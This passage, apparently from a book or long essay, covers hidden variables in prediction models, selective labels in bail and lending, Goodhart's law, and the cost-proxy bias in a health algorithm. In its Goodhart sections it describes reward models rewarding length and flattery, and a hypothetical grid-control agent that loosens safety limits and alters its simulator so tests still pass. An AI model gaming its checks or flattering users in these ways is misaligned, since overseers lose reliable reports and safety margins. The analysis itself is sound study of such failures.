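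Here U is the treatment, and the hospital changes how often patients receive it by acting on the model's prediction, whereas the shift in the parcel example came from outside. No held-out test could reveal this problem, because the held-out patients with asthma also got intensive care, and 5% is the correct prediction for them. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* likewise explains that patients with asthma are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

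Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a neural network that has learned the asthma pattern. Developers could retrain it without those patients, delete the asthma input, or relabel the patients as if they had died, although this confuses receiving care with dying. In a simpler model, they can change the sign of the weight on asthma. Each repair depends on someone having spotted the problem. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. Its researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low-risk if doctors treated them aggressively too.

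Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients get more care and get it earlier, but did not confirm it.

More accurate records would not solve the problem. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* argues that health records reflect the routines of the hospital that made them even when every entry is accurate, so a model trained where doctors treat sepsis aggressively learns different signals from one trained elsewhere.

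### When someone else knows the missing fact

In 2018 the American property website Zillow began buying, renovating and reselling houses. The business, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting each house's sale price. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business. Michigan Public (2021) reported a loss of about $304 million in the third quarter, after Zillow had bought houses for more than it now expected to get for them. It had bought 9,680 houses in those three months and sold 3,032.

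An unmeasured variable could produce such losses because the owner of a house knows things about it that are missing from a price model's data. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a certain kind of house is worth $300,000 on average. Half of these houses have hidden damp and are worth $280,000, and the rest are worth $320,000. Zillow offers $300,000 for each. Every owner of a damp house accepts. If 40% of the other owners also accept, because they want a quick sale, the houses Zillow buys are worth about $291,000 on average, and it loses about $9,000 on each before costs. The model's estimate is right on average for all these houses but too high for the ones whose owners accept, an effect economists call adverse selection. More data on ordinary sales would not correct the error, because those sales include houses both with and without damp.

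Zillow gave different reasons at the time. In its announcement of the closure (Zillow, 2021), chief executive Rich Barton said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company struggled to forecast prices more than six months ahead, and the business needed too much capital. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that when Zillow first paused its purchases, it blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. A house that waits months for builders is exposed to price changes for longer, so the backlog would have made forecasting errors more expensive. The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can’t Forecast Future Home Prices* adds COVID-19 and an imbalance between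 supply and demand to the company's reasons.

Future prices are also missing from the data, but sellers don't know them either. A more thorough inspection would reveal damp, whereas the only protection against an unpredictable market is to hold fewer houses or hold them for less time. If the market moved against Zillow, similar houses nearby should also have sold for less than forecast, whoever owned them. If sellers exploited what they knew, Zillow's houses should have resold for less than similar houses sold in the same months. Quarterly totals can't distinguish between these explanations, so Zillow Offers shows that a large business can fail when its price forecasts are wrong, but not that sellers' private knowledge was the reason.

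### Contextual errors in medical AI

Newer medical AI systems are not limited to a fixed list of inputs and can use doctors' notes, scans and laboratory results. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Patient, Many Contexts* that these systems still make contextual errors, which are outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are wrong because some context is missing or the model has misunderstood it. For example, a model might recommend a drug that needs weekly blood tests to a patient who lives four hours from the nearest laboratory.

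Li, Reis and colleagues give two common causes. Models often do worse in a hospital, region or population other than the one that supplied their training data. Many also learn from medical literature, exam-style questions or narrow tasks, which do not reflect the complexity of real care. The usual remedies are limited. Developers can train a model further on local cases, but this requires carefully prepared data for each setting. They can connect it to a database of relevant documents, but this works only if the database covers the patient's situation, and such material is scarce for people in poor regions or speakers of less common languages.

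They propose context switching, in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, the patient or the available data during use, without retraining. If a tumour sample were missing, for instance, the model would rely on laboratory values and notes instead. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, a later version of the article, presents the same idea. Both describe a vision for future systems, so they are weak evidence about how well context switching would work.

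The definition of contextual error covers two problems that need different solutions. A model may ignore the four-hour journey even though the record mentions it, and a better model could avoid that mistake. If nobody wrote the journey down, reasoning more flexibly about the record won't reveal it, and the model needs another way to get the fact, such as asking the patient. Li, Reis and colleagues describe context switching as applying existing knowledge flexibly rather than acquiring new knowledge, so it addresses only the first problem.

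### Whether people do better with the missing facts

A natural response is to let a person who can see the broken leg overrule the formula. Psychologists were already arguing about this in the 1940s, when Gordon Allport objected to saying that a delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of similar delinquents do. He held that the individual is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict which. This is the unmeasured-variable argument applied to people. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients either.

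Meehl made the dispute testable by asking whether clinicians or formulas predict better from the same information. One early test came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. He scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age and past employment, and added up the points. The totals were right for 86% of the men they marked as unlikely to break parole and 51% of those they marked as likely to. Two prison psychiatrists were right for 85% and 80% of the first group and 30% and 51% of the second, and they left some men unclassified.

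Later comparisons had similar results. Recht summarises a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions, in which formulas were at least about five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition. If we judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction is the average outcome for each kind of record, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate it. But the derivation assumes that people with identical records must get identical predictions. A clinician who notices the broken leg knows something that isn't in the record and doesn't have to give that patient the same prediction, so the derivation doesn't apply to cases where an unmeasured variable matters.

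Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice such things, but argued that the clinician's exceptions should face the same test as the formula. In 1989, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, argued that people see exceptions too often, and so do worse than the formula when they are free to depart from it.

Glotz's Fridays show how easily that can happen. Suppose that in 1,000 Fridays Glotz goes to the cinema on 900, has a broken leg on 20, and stays at home for other reasons on 80. A friend who always predicts the cinema is right 900 times. A friend who predicts a night at home only on the 20 broken-leg Fridays is right 920 times. A friend who catches all 20 but also imagines a reason to stay at home on 80 of the other Fridays, picked roughly at random, is right only about 853 times. About 24 such mistaken reasons are enough to cancel the benefit of spotting every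 broken leg.

### Outcomes that earlier decisions hid

To judge whether experts' exceptions are any good, researchers need to know how the cases turned out, but the expert's decision often prevents them from finding out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. The outcome labels therefore exist only for selected cases, and the judges or lenders who chose them may have used facts that nobody recorded.

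Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Suppose judges know that a certain gang tattoo is a strong sign of risk and never release a young defendant who has one, but the data doesn't record tattoos. A model trained on released young defendants learns the risk of those without the tattoo and assigns it to all young defendants. A court that followed the model would start releasing those with the tattoo.

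Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model mainly predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. To avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers used a method called contraction. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose outcomes were all known, and simulated jailing more of them in order of the model's predicted risk. They could compare the results with stricter judges' decisions because cases are assigned more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Compared with the lenient judges, stricter ones jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Following the model's ranking would have achieved the same reduction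 by jailing an extra 6.3%.

They also tested whether judges' unrecorded information was useful by training a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, without defendants' tattoos, demeanour or anything else outside the data. If that information helped, the judges should have done better than the model, but the model did better by a wide margin. On average, what the judges saw in the courtroom made their decisions worse.

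An average can hide a skilled minority, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found one among judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. These judges receive a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant and may overrule the recommendation. For each judge, the study compared the rate of defendant misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) with the rate that would have resulted from following the score while releasing the same share of defendants. Holding that share fixed separates skill from leniency, since a judge who is merely more lenient would match the score.

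The comparison required outcomes for some people whom judges had jailed, which Angelova and colleagues estimated by extrapolation. Suppose that among low-risk defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 11%. A straight line through these invented figures gives 12% for a judge who releases everyone, which is the estimated rate for the whole group. The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge's release rate, but other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

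Overall, the judges' departures from the recommendations raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% of all judges did no better than they would have by overruling it at random. These results support Dawes, Faust and Meehl. But the other 10% did better than both the score and a model that imitated their decisions from the recorded facts, so they must have been using useful information that the data did not contain.

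In a survey, the skilled judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money than the less skilled judges did, and less weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

Facts missing from the data do sometimes decide the outcome, but adding a human reviewer is an unreliable way of finding them. Recording the useful facts may work better. For example, a court could add a question about a defendant's finances to the form. Similarly, a study of radiologists that Angelova and colleagues cite found that an algorithm's predictions did not improve the radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the case.

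### What bounds and sensitivity analysis can recover

Even without the missing facts, researchers can work out how wrong a conclusion could be. Suppose judges see 1,000 young defendants, jail the 300 with tattoos and release the other 700, of whom 70 miss their court date. If the judges had released everyone, between 70 and 370 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 300 did. This range, 7% to 37%, is a bound, and it needs no assumption about how tattoos relate to risk. A sensitivity analysis adds an assumption and varies it. If the jailed defendants are at most twice as likely to miss court as the released ones, the upper limit falls to 13%, and if they are at most three times as likely, it falls to 16%.

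Kleinberg and colleagues used both methods. Their main estimate was that the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same records. Under the worst-case assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58.3% of the estimated reduction remained. Most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes were known.

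In other cases the bounds are too wide to settle anything. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues and applies it to small loans. When a model would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows who was right. When the model would approve a loan that the officer refused, there is no record. If the cost of a bad loan is 1 and the cost of wrongly refusing a good borrower is c, the range of possible differences in average cost between the model and the officers has width

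$$(1+c)\times P(\text{officer refuses and model approves})$$

Suppose there are 1,000 applications and c = 0.5. The model would refuse 100 loans that officers approved, 30 of which went unpaid. This saves 30 and costs 0.5 × 70 = 35, so the model does 5 worse than the officers on these loans. It would also approve 100 loans that officers refused. If all of those borrowers would default, the model does 100 worse on them, and if all would repay, it does 50 better. Overall, the model could do anywhere from 105 worse to 45 better than the officers. Collecting a million applications instead of 1,000 would not narrow this range, because its width depends only on how often the model approves loans that officers refuse.

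Comparing two groups of people who make real decisions is easier. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to officers with or without AI advice. Apart from chance, both groups then contain the same share of good borrowers. If the advised officers lend to 10 more good borrowers, they must also have wrongly refused 10 fewer, even though nobody knows which refused applicants were good borrowers. The unknown quantities cancel, so with enough cases the trial can measure the difference between the groups exactly. It cannot exactly measure how a model would perform alone, although D'Amour notes that combining data from both groups gives tighter bounds on the model than either group alone.

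Random assignment can also improve the model. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* reports more accurate predictions for New York defendants after using the near-random assignment of judges to correct for the missing outcomes. Without something like this, the standard corrections often fail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these corrections can fail even when the data include every relevant fact. For example, if judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to reweight.

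All these methods describe the population that produced the data, and a new site adds another unknown. If a share s of the routes at the new depot has roadworks, the lateness rate there is 5% + 80% × s, which could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. If the depot manager estimates that 40% to 60% of routes are affected, the range narrows to between 37% and 53%, which no quantity of old parcel records could achieve. Even this calculation requires knowing how often parcels are late with and without roadworks. If nobody has ever recorded roadworks, the firm knows only the 9%, and the rate at the new depot could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To do better, the firm would have to record roadworks and late parcels on each route for a few weeks.

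## The view that the measured target is not the real goal

Suppose the parcel firm now records roadworks and has stopped its model from using the depot code. The predictions may still be wrong, because the firm trained the model on drivers' scans, and some drivers scan parcels still in the van. More data or a larger network would only make the model better at predicting scans.

On this view, the problem is the target, which is only a proxy for what the developers want. A proxy can be a label that a model learns to predict, as with the scans, or a score that a system acts to raise, as when the firm lets a program plan its routes and rewards it for early scans. A model that only predicts scans copies the drivers' bad habits, but a program that plans routes might also send more parcels to the drivers who scan early, which would make the problem worse. Many AI safety researchers worry more about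 proxies as systems improve, because a more capable system has more ways to raise a score.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities start using it to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply rises and falls with spending, and set a target for that measure. Banks can then move business into accounts that the measure leaves out, and the measure no longer tracks spending.

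The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly wrote that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's version arguably came first. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, attribute it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, say that Keith Hoskin reworded the law and Strathern popularised his wording.

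### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal, and these often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect measure mixes the goal with error, so picking a high score also tends to mean picking a favourable error. If the parcel firm promotes the driver with last month's best on-time rate, it probably promotes a good driver who also had light traffic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score.

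In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the link between the measured target and the real goal no longer holds. The firm's vans have always carried 60 to 100 parcels, and fuller vans made more deliveries an hour because their stops were closer together. A scheduling program that maximises parcels per van puts 200 in each, and deliveries slow down because drivers have to search for the right box. The link may have been only approximate all along, with an error too small to matter at ordinary loads. Or it may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In both cases, the optimiser itself causes the distribution shift.

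Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. For example, a delivery firm's customers may get their parcels on time more often when they receive a text that morning, because the well-run depots are the ones that send texts. If the firm orders every depot to send texts, the badly run depots will still be late. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how far a learned score drifts from a better one under optimisation, gives a similar example for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training a chatbot to score well then produces longer answers that are no better. Scoring models may learn to reward flattery in the same way, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

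Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Drivers who scan parcels early are an example, since their pay depends on the scans and the customer's wait doesn't affect them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional Goodhart is not what the original law was about. The second objection seems right. Goodhart described a relationship that breaks once people act on it, whereas a score inflated by luck would mislead the firm even if no driver had responded to it. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. The distinction matters in practice because a firm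 can calculate a discount for luck, but no fixed discount will deal with drivers who keep finding new ways to raise their scores.

### How much of a high score is real

The size of the discount follows from a simple model. Write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy:

$$M = G + e$$

For a driver, let G be the real on-time rate, M the rate that the firm measured last month, and e the effect of luck, with G and M counted in percentage points above or below the average driver. Suppose G and e are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with variances a and b. The firm wants to estimate G by multiplying the measured score by some number k. The best k is the one for which the leftover error, G − kM, has no remaining correlation with M:

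$$\text{Cov}(G-kM,\;M) \;=\; a - k(a+b) \;=\; 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Because the variables are normal, the expected real performance of a driver who scores m is therefore

$$E[G \mid M=m] \;=\; \frac{a}{a+b}\,m$$

Suppose real ability has a standard deviation of 4 points and luck has one of 3 points. Then a = 16, b = 9 and k = 0.64. If a driver scored 10 points above average, we would expect about 6.4 of those points to come from ability and 3.6 from luck. The fraction k is also the square of the correlation between M and G, so the correlation here is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the points above average would be expected to come from ability, compared with only 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

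In this model, optimising harder means choosing the best driver from a larger pool. The table gives the average result in points above the mean.

| Drivers to choose from | Measured lead of the top scorer | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

The gap between the chosen driver's score and its true value grows with the pool of drivers, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no imperfect measure can avoid this. But the chosen driver's real lead grows too, so the firm does better by choosing from more drivers. Multiplying every score by 0.64 corrects the firm's expectations without changing which driver it picks. Correcting for luck would change the choice only if luck affected some scores more than others, as it does for new drivers with few deliveries.

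The measure is less useful for comparing the best drivers. Across all drivers, M and G correlate at 0.8. Among the top 1% by score, the correlation is only about 0.38, because these drivers' scores are close together while their real abilities still vary.

### When more optimisation becomes useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that this reassuring result depends on assuming a normal distribution. They select the top fraction α of candidates by M, compute the correlation between M and G within that group, and let α shrink towards zero. If the correlation goes to zero, they call it a weak Goodhart's law, because optimising further is useless. If it becomes negative, they call it a strong Goodhart's law, because optimising further does harm. Which one applies depends on the tail of e, or how quickly large errors become rare.

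To see why, suppose the parcel firm tests route plans in a simulator. Half of the plans are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and the simulator's score adds an independent error e. Among the plans that score at least m, the fraction that are good is

$$\frac{P(e \ge m-1)}{P(e \ge m-1)+P(e \ge m)}$$

because a good plan needs an error of only m − 1 to reach the threshold and a bad one needs m. The table compares three kinds of error with a similar spread: a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with P(e ≥ x) = e⁻ˣ (where the e on the right is the constant 2.718), and a power-law error with P(e ≥ x) = 1/x³ for x above 1.

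| Minimum score m | Good plans, normal error | Good plans, exponential error | Good plans, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a plan scoring 10 is almost certainly good. With exponential errors, a good plan's advantage stays the same however high the firm sets the minimum score. With power-law errors, huge errors are only slightly rarer than nearly huge ones. A plan that scores 100 has almost certainly hit a bug in the simulator, and bugs help good and bad plans about equally. The firm would then do best with a minimum score near 2. If it accepts only the highest scores, its choice is little better than random.

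El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the goal levelled off. With power-law errors, it rose and then fell back to the level it would have had without selection. When the goal also follows a power law, the highest scores are trustworthy if excellent candidates are more common than enormous errors. If enormous errors are more common, the correlation between score and goal turns negative, although in one of their examples this began only when they selected about one candidate in four million.

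From the power-law case they derive a rule of thumb that selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The limit is roughly the top half of the candidates for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too strict for the drivers, whose luck was normally distributed, and picking the very best scorer helped there even with ρ = 0.8. Using the rule sensibly therefore requires knowing the tail of the error distribution, and a firm that has tested a few hundred ordinary plans has seen very few extreme errors.

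One reason to expect heavy tails is feedback between a system and its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user slowly comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The researchers scored 100,000 versions of the recommender with a measure that underestimated this effect. Across all versions, the measured score correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a real satisfaction score of only 986. The best version had a real score of 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

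### When the error depends on the goal

The error in a measure often depends on the goal, although we have treated the two as independent so far. A driver who is running late has the most reason to scan parcels early, so the measure overstates performance most where performance is worst.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence. If G and e are both normal with covariance c, the real part of a very high score becomes

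$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

For the drivers, with a = 16 and b = 9, independence gives 64%. If c = 6, so that errors tend to raise the better drivers' scores, the figure falls to 59%. If c = −6, so that errors tend to raise the worse drivers' scores, it rises to 77%, because a driver who scores well despite this is probably very good. Whenever the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the firm selects more strictly, even though its correlation with the measure among top scorers goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

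The result is much worse when errors have a heavy tail and the largest errors occur with low values of the goal. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. Its expected value among candidates that score above m is roughly 1/m^(b−1) for large m, where b is now larger when the tail is lighter. At m = 100, this is about one ten-thousandth if b = 3 and one millionth if b = 4. Lighter tails therefore make the decline faster in this example, whereas heavier tails caused the problem when errors were independent of the goal. A parcel firm might see something similar if it looked for drivers with perfect records. Good drivers are sometimes late, and those with no late scans may be the ones who scan the whole load before they set off.

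The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. In the 2025 paper, "strong" means that the goal falls to its lowest possible value, and "weak" means that it stays below its highest. The simulator with power-law errors is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved that when the error depends on the goal, the expected goal can fall without limit as the measure rises. This can happen if the error has its heaviest tail for the worst outcomes, even when the average error is zero for every value of the goal.

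### How a proxy neglects what it leaves out

A proxy can also do harm without bad luck, bugs or cheating. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one in the objective, so it would not have settled.

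Their example is a website's recommender. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is their sum. Users' attention is limited, so the model requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The table follows the optimisation from an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being.

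| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy works well at first because the site had been neglecting revenue and engagement. Past the third row, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse off than if it had never used the recommender. The proxy score rises throughout, so the designers would see no sign of trouble in the numbers they collect.

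The damage in this table is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when every attribute has strongly diminishing returns. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

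A critic could argue that the attributes do not compete. A parcel firm that rewards speed may get careful driving too, because accidents cause delays, in which case leaving care out of the objective does little harm. But the theorem concerns the limit, when the firm has made every improvement that helps both. A critic could also object that real systems stop long before the limit and that people revise the objective along the way.

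Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under two conditions, designers can reach the best possible point by repeatedly revising the objective. At each step, they put the J attributes that add the most value per unit of resources into the objective. In the table, these are revenue and engagement at first. By the third row, all four attributes are equal on this measure, so the designers stop. The conditions are that the machine never wastes resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the objective. Without the condition on waste, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. Another remedy is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the objective leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the designers would need a way to protect many things that they haven't written down.

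### How much a designer would have to specify

If missing attributes are the problem, the designers could try to write a more complete objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information such an objective would need to contain. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the score.

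They compare two ways of knowing nothing about what people want. An agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over. A very capable agent that maximises a random objective could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between the results of these two agents. They prove that an objective which keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about people's real preferences:

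$$\frac{1}{p}\;\Big[\,V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{r} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-r}\,\Big]$$

Here r is the average value that an agent produces by maximising a random objective, plus half its standard deviation. The quantity in brackets grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, because the designers then need more information to pick one out. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. The formula includes p because the designers write the objective before the agent learns which outcomes are possible. If each acceptable outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being achievable, the designers have to identify about a thousand of them in the objective for one to be available.

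If V† = 0.5 and r = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. The objective then needs at least 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte, if p is one in a million, but about 500 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion. So whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues argue that these quantities are extreme in realistic cases. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

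Their main example of a catastrophe is an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a huge blackout more likely. The designers could forbid each trick they thought of, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

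The assumption most open to challenge is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other. People and trained models generalise much better than that. Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. Here p is the chance of achieving some outcome in a group. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes are usually either all achievable or all out of reach. A critic could reply that some groups are very broad. If "the lights stay on and nothing else changes much" counts as one group, and a capable agent can achieve it half the time, then 1/p is only 2 and the bound is tiny.

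The theorem also assumes that the objective is fixed in advance, that knowing what is achievable gives no information about what is good, and that the agent maximises its objective perfectly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that training never produces a perfect maximiser, because the data are finite, the network is limited and the optimisation stops early. They see this as a further problem, because each of these errors adds another gap between what developers intend and what the system does. Marklund and colleagues leave open when their theory applies to systems that stop learning once deployed, as most current AI systems do.

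Their other main result concerns weaker agents, which gain from raising the proxy but are penalised for moving away from a harmless starting behaviour. A number λ sets how much the proxy counts. They prove that however little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero will do better than random behaviour, provided that some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. The theorem shows only that a good setting exists, so developers would still have to find it for each system.

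Maier and colleagues think nobody can find in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They add that harmful optimisation is plausibly the default. The mathematics supports their caution better than this last claim, because whether optimisation turns harmful depends on the tail of the error and on how the error is related to the goal, and there is little evidence about either for real systems. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning people's preferences while it works, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, which would preserve more of the benefit of optimisation than a limit does.

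### Health cost in place of health need

The best-documented case in deployed AI is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to the program's scores, its inputs and data on the patients' later health. The program covered 70 million patients a year, according to slides about the study from SCAN Health Plan, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

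The program predicted each patient's health care costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically enrolled patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

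The program predicted cost well, so a held-out test on cost would have revealed few problems. Cost was the wrong target because the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill, largely because they have worse access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active conditions and cost $8,442 a year, while White patients had 1.20 and cost $7,540. That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, although this ratio ignores how severe each condition was. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* adds that, when spending was the same, more of the money spent on Black patients often went to emergencies such as diabetes complications.

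In the model, M is cost, G is need, and the error e is systematically lower for Black patients. The case shows that a proxy can look accurate on the measure that developers check and still direct help away from very ill patients. It is not evidence that optimisation pressure breaks a good proxy, because cost understated Black patients' need before any optimisation.

Developers can repair the algorithm by changing its label. They can keep the same records and train the model to predict a direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. The same article cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical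 of an industry whose products score roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms, but it does not say that Obermeyer and colleagues' study prompted the request.

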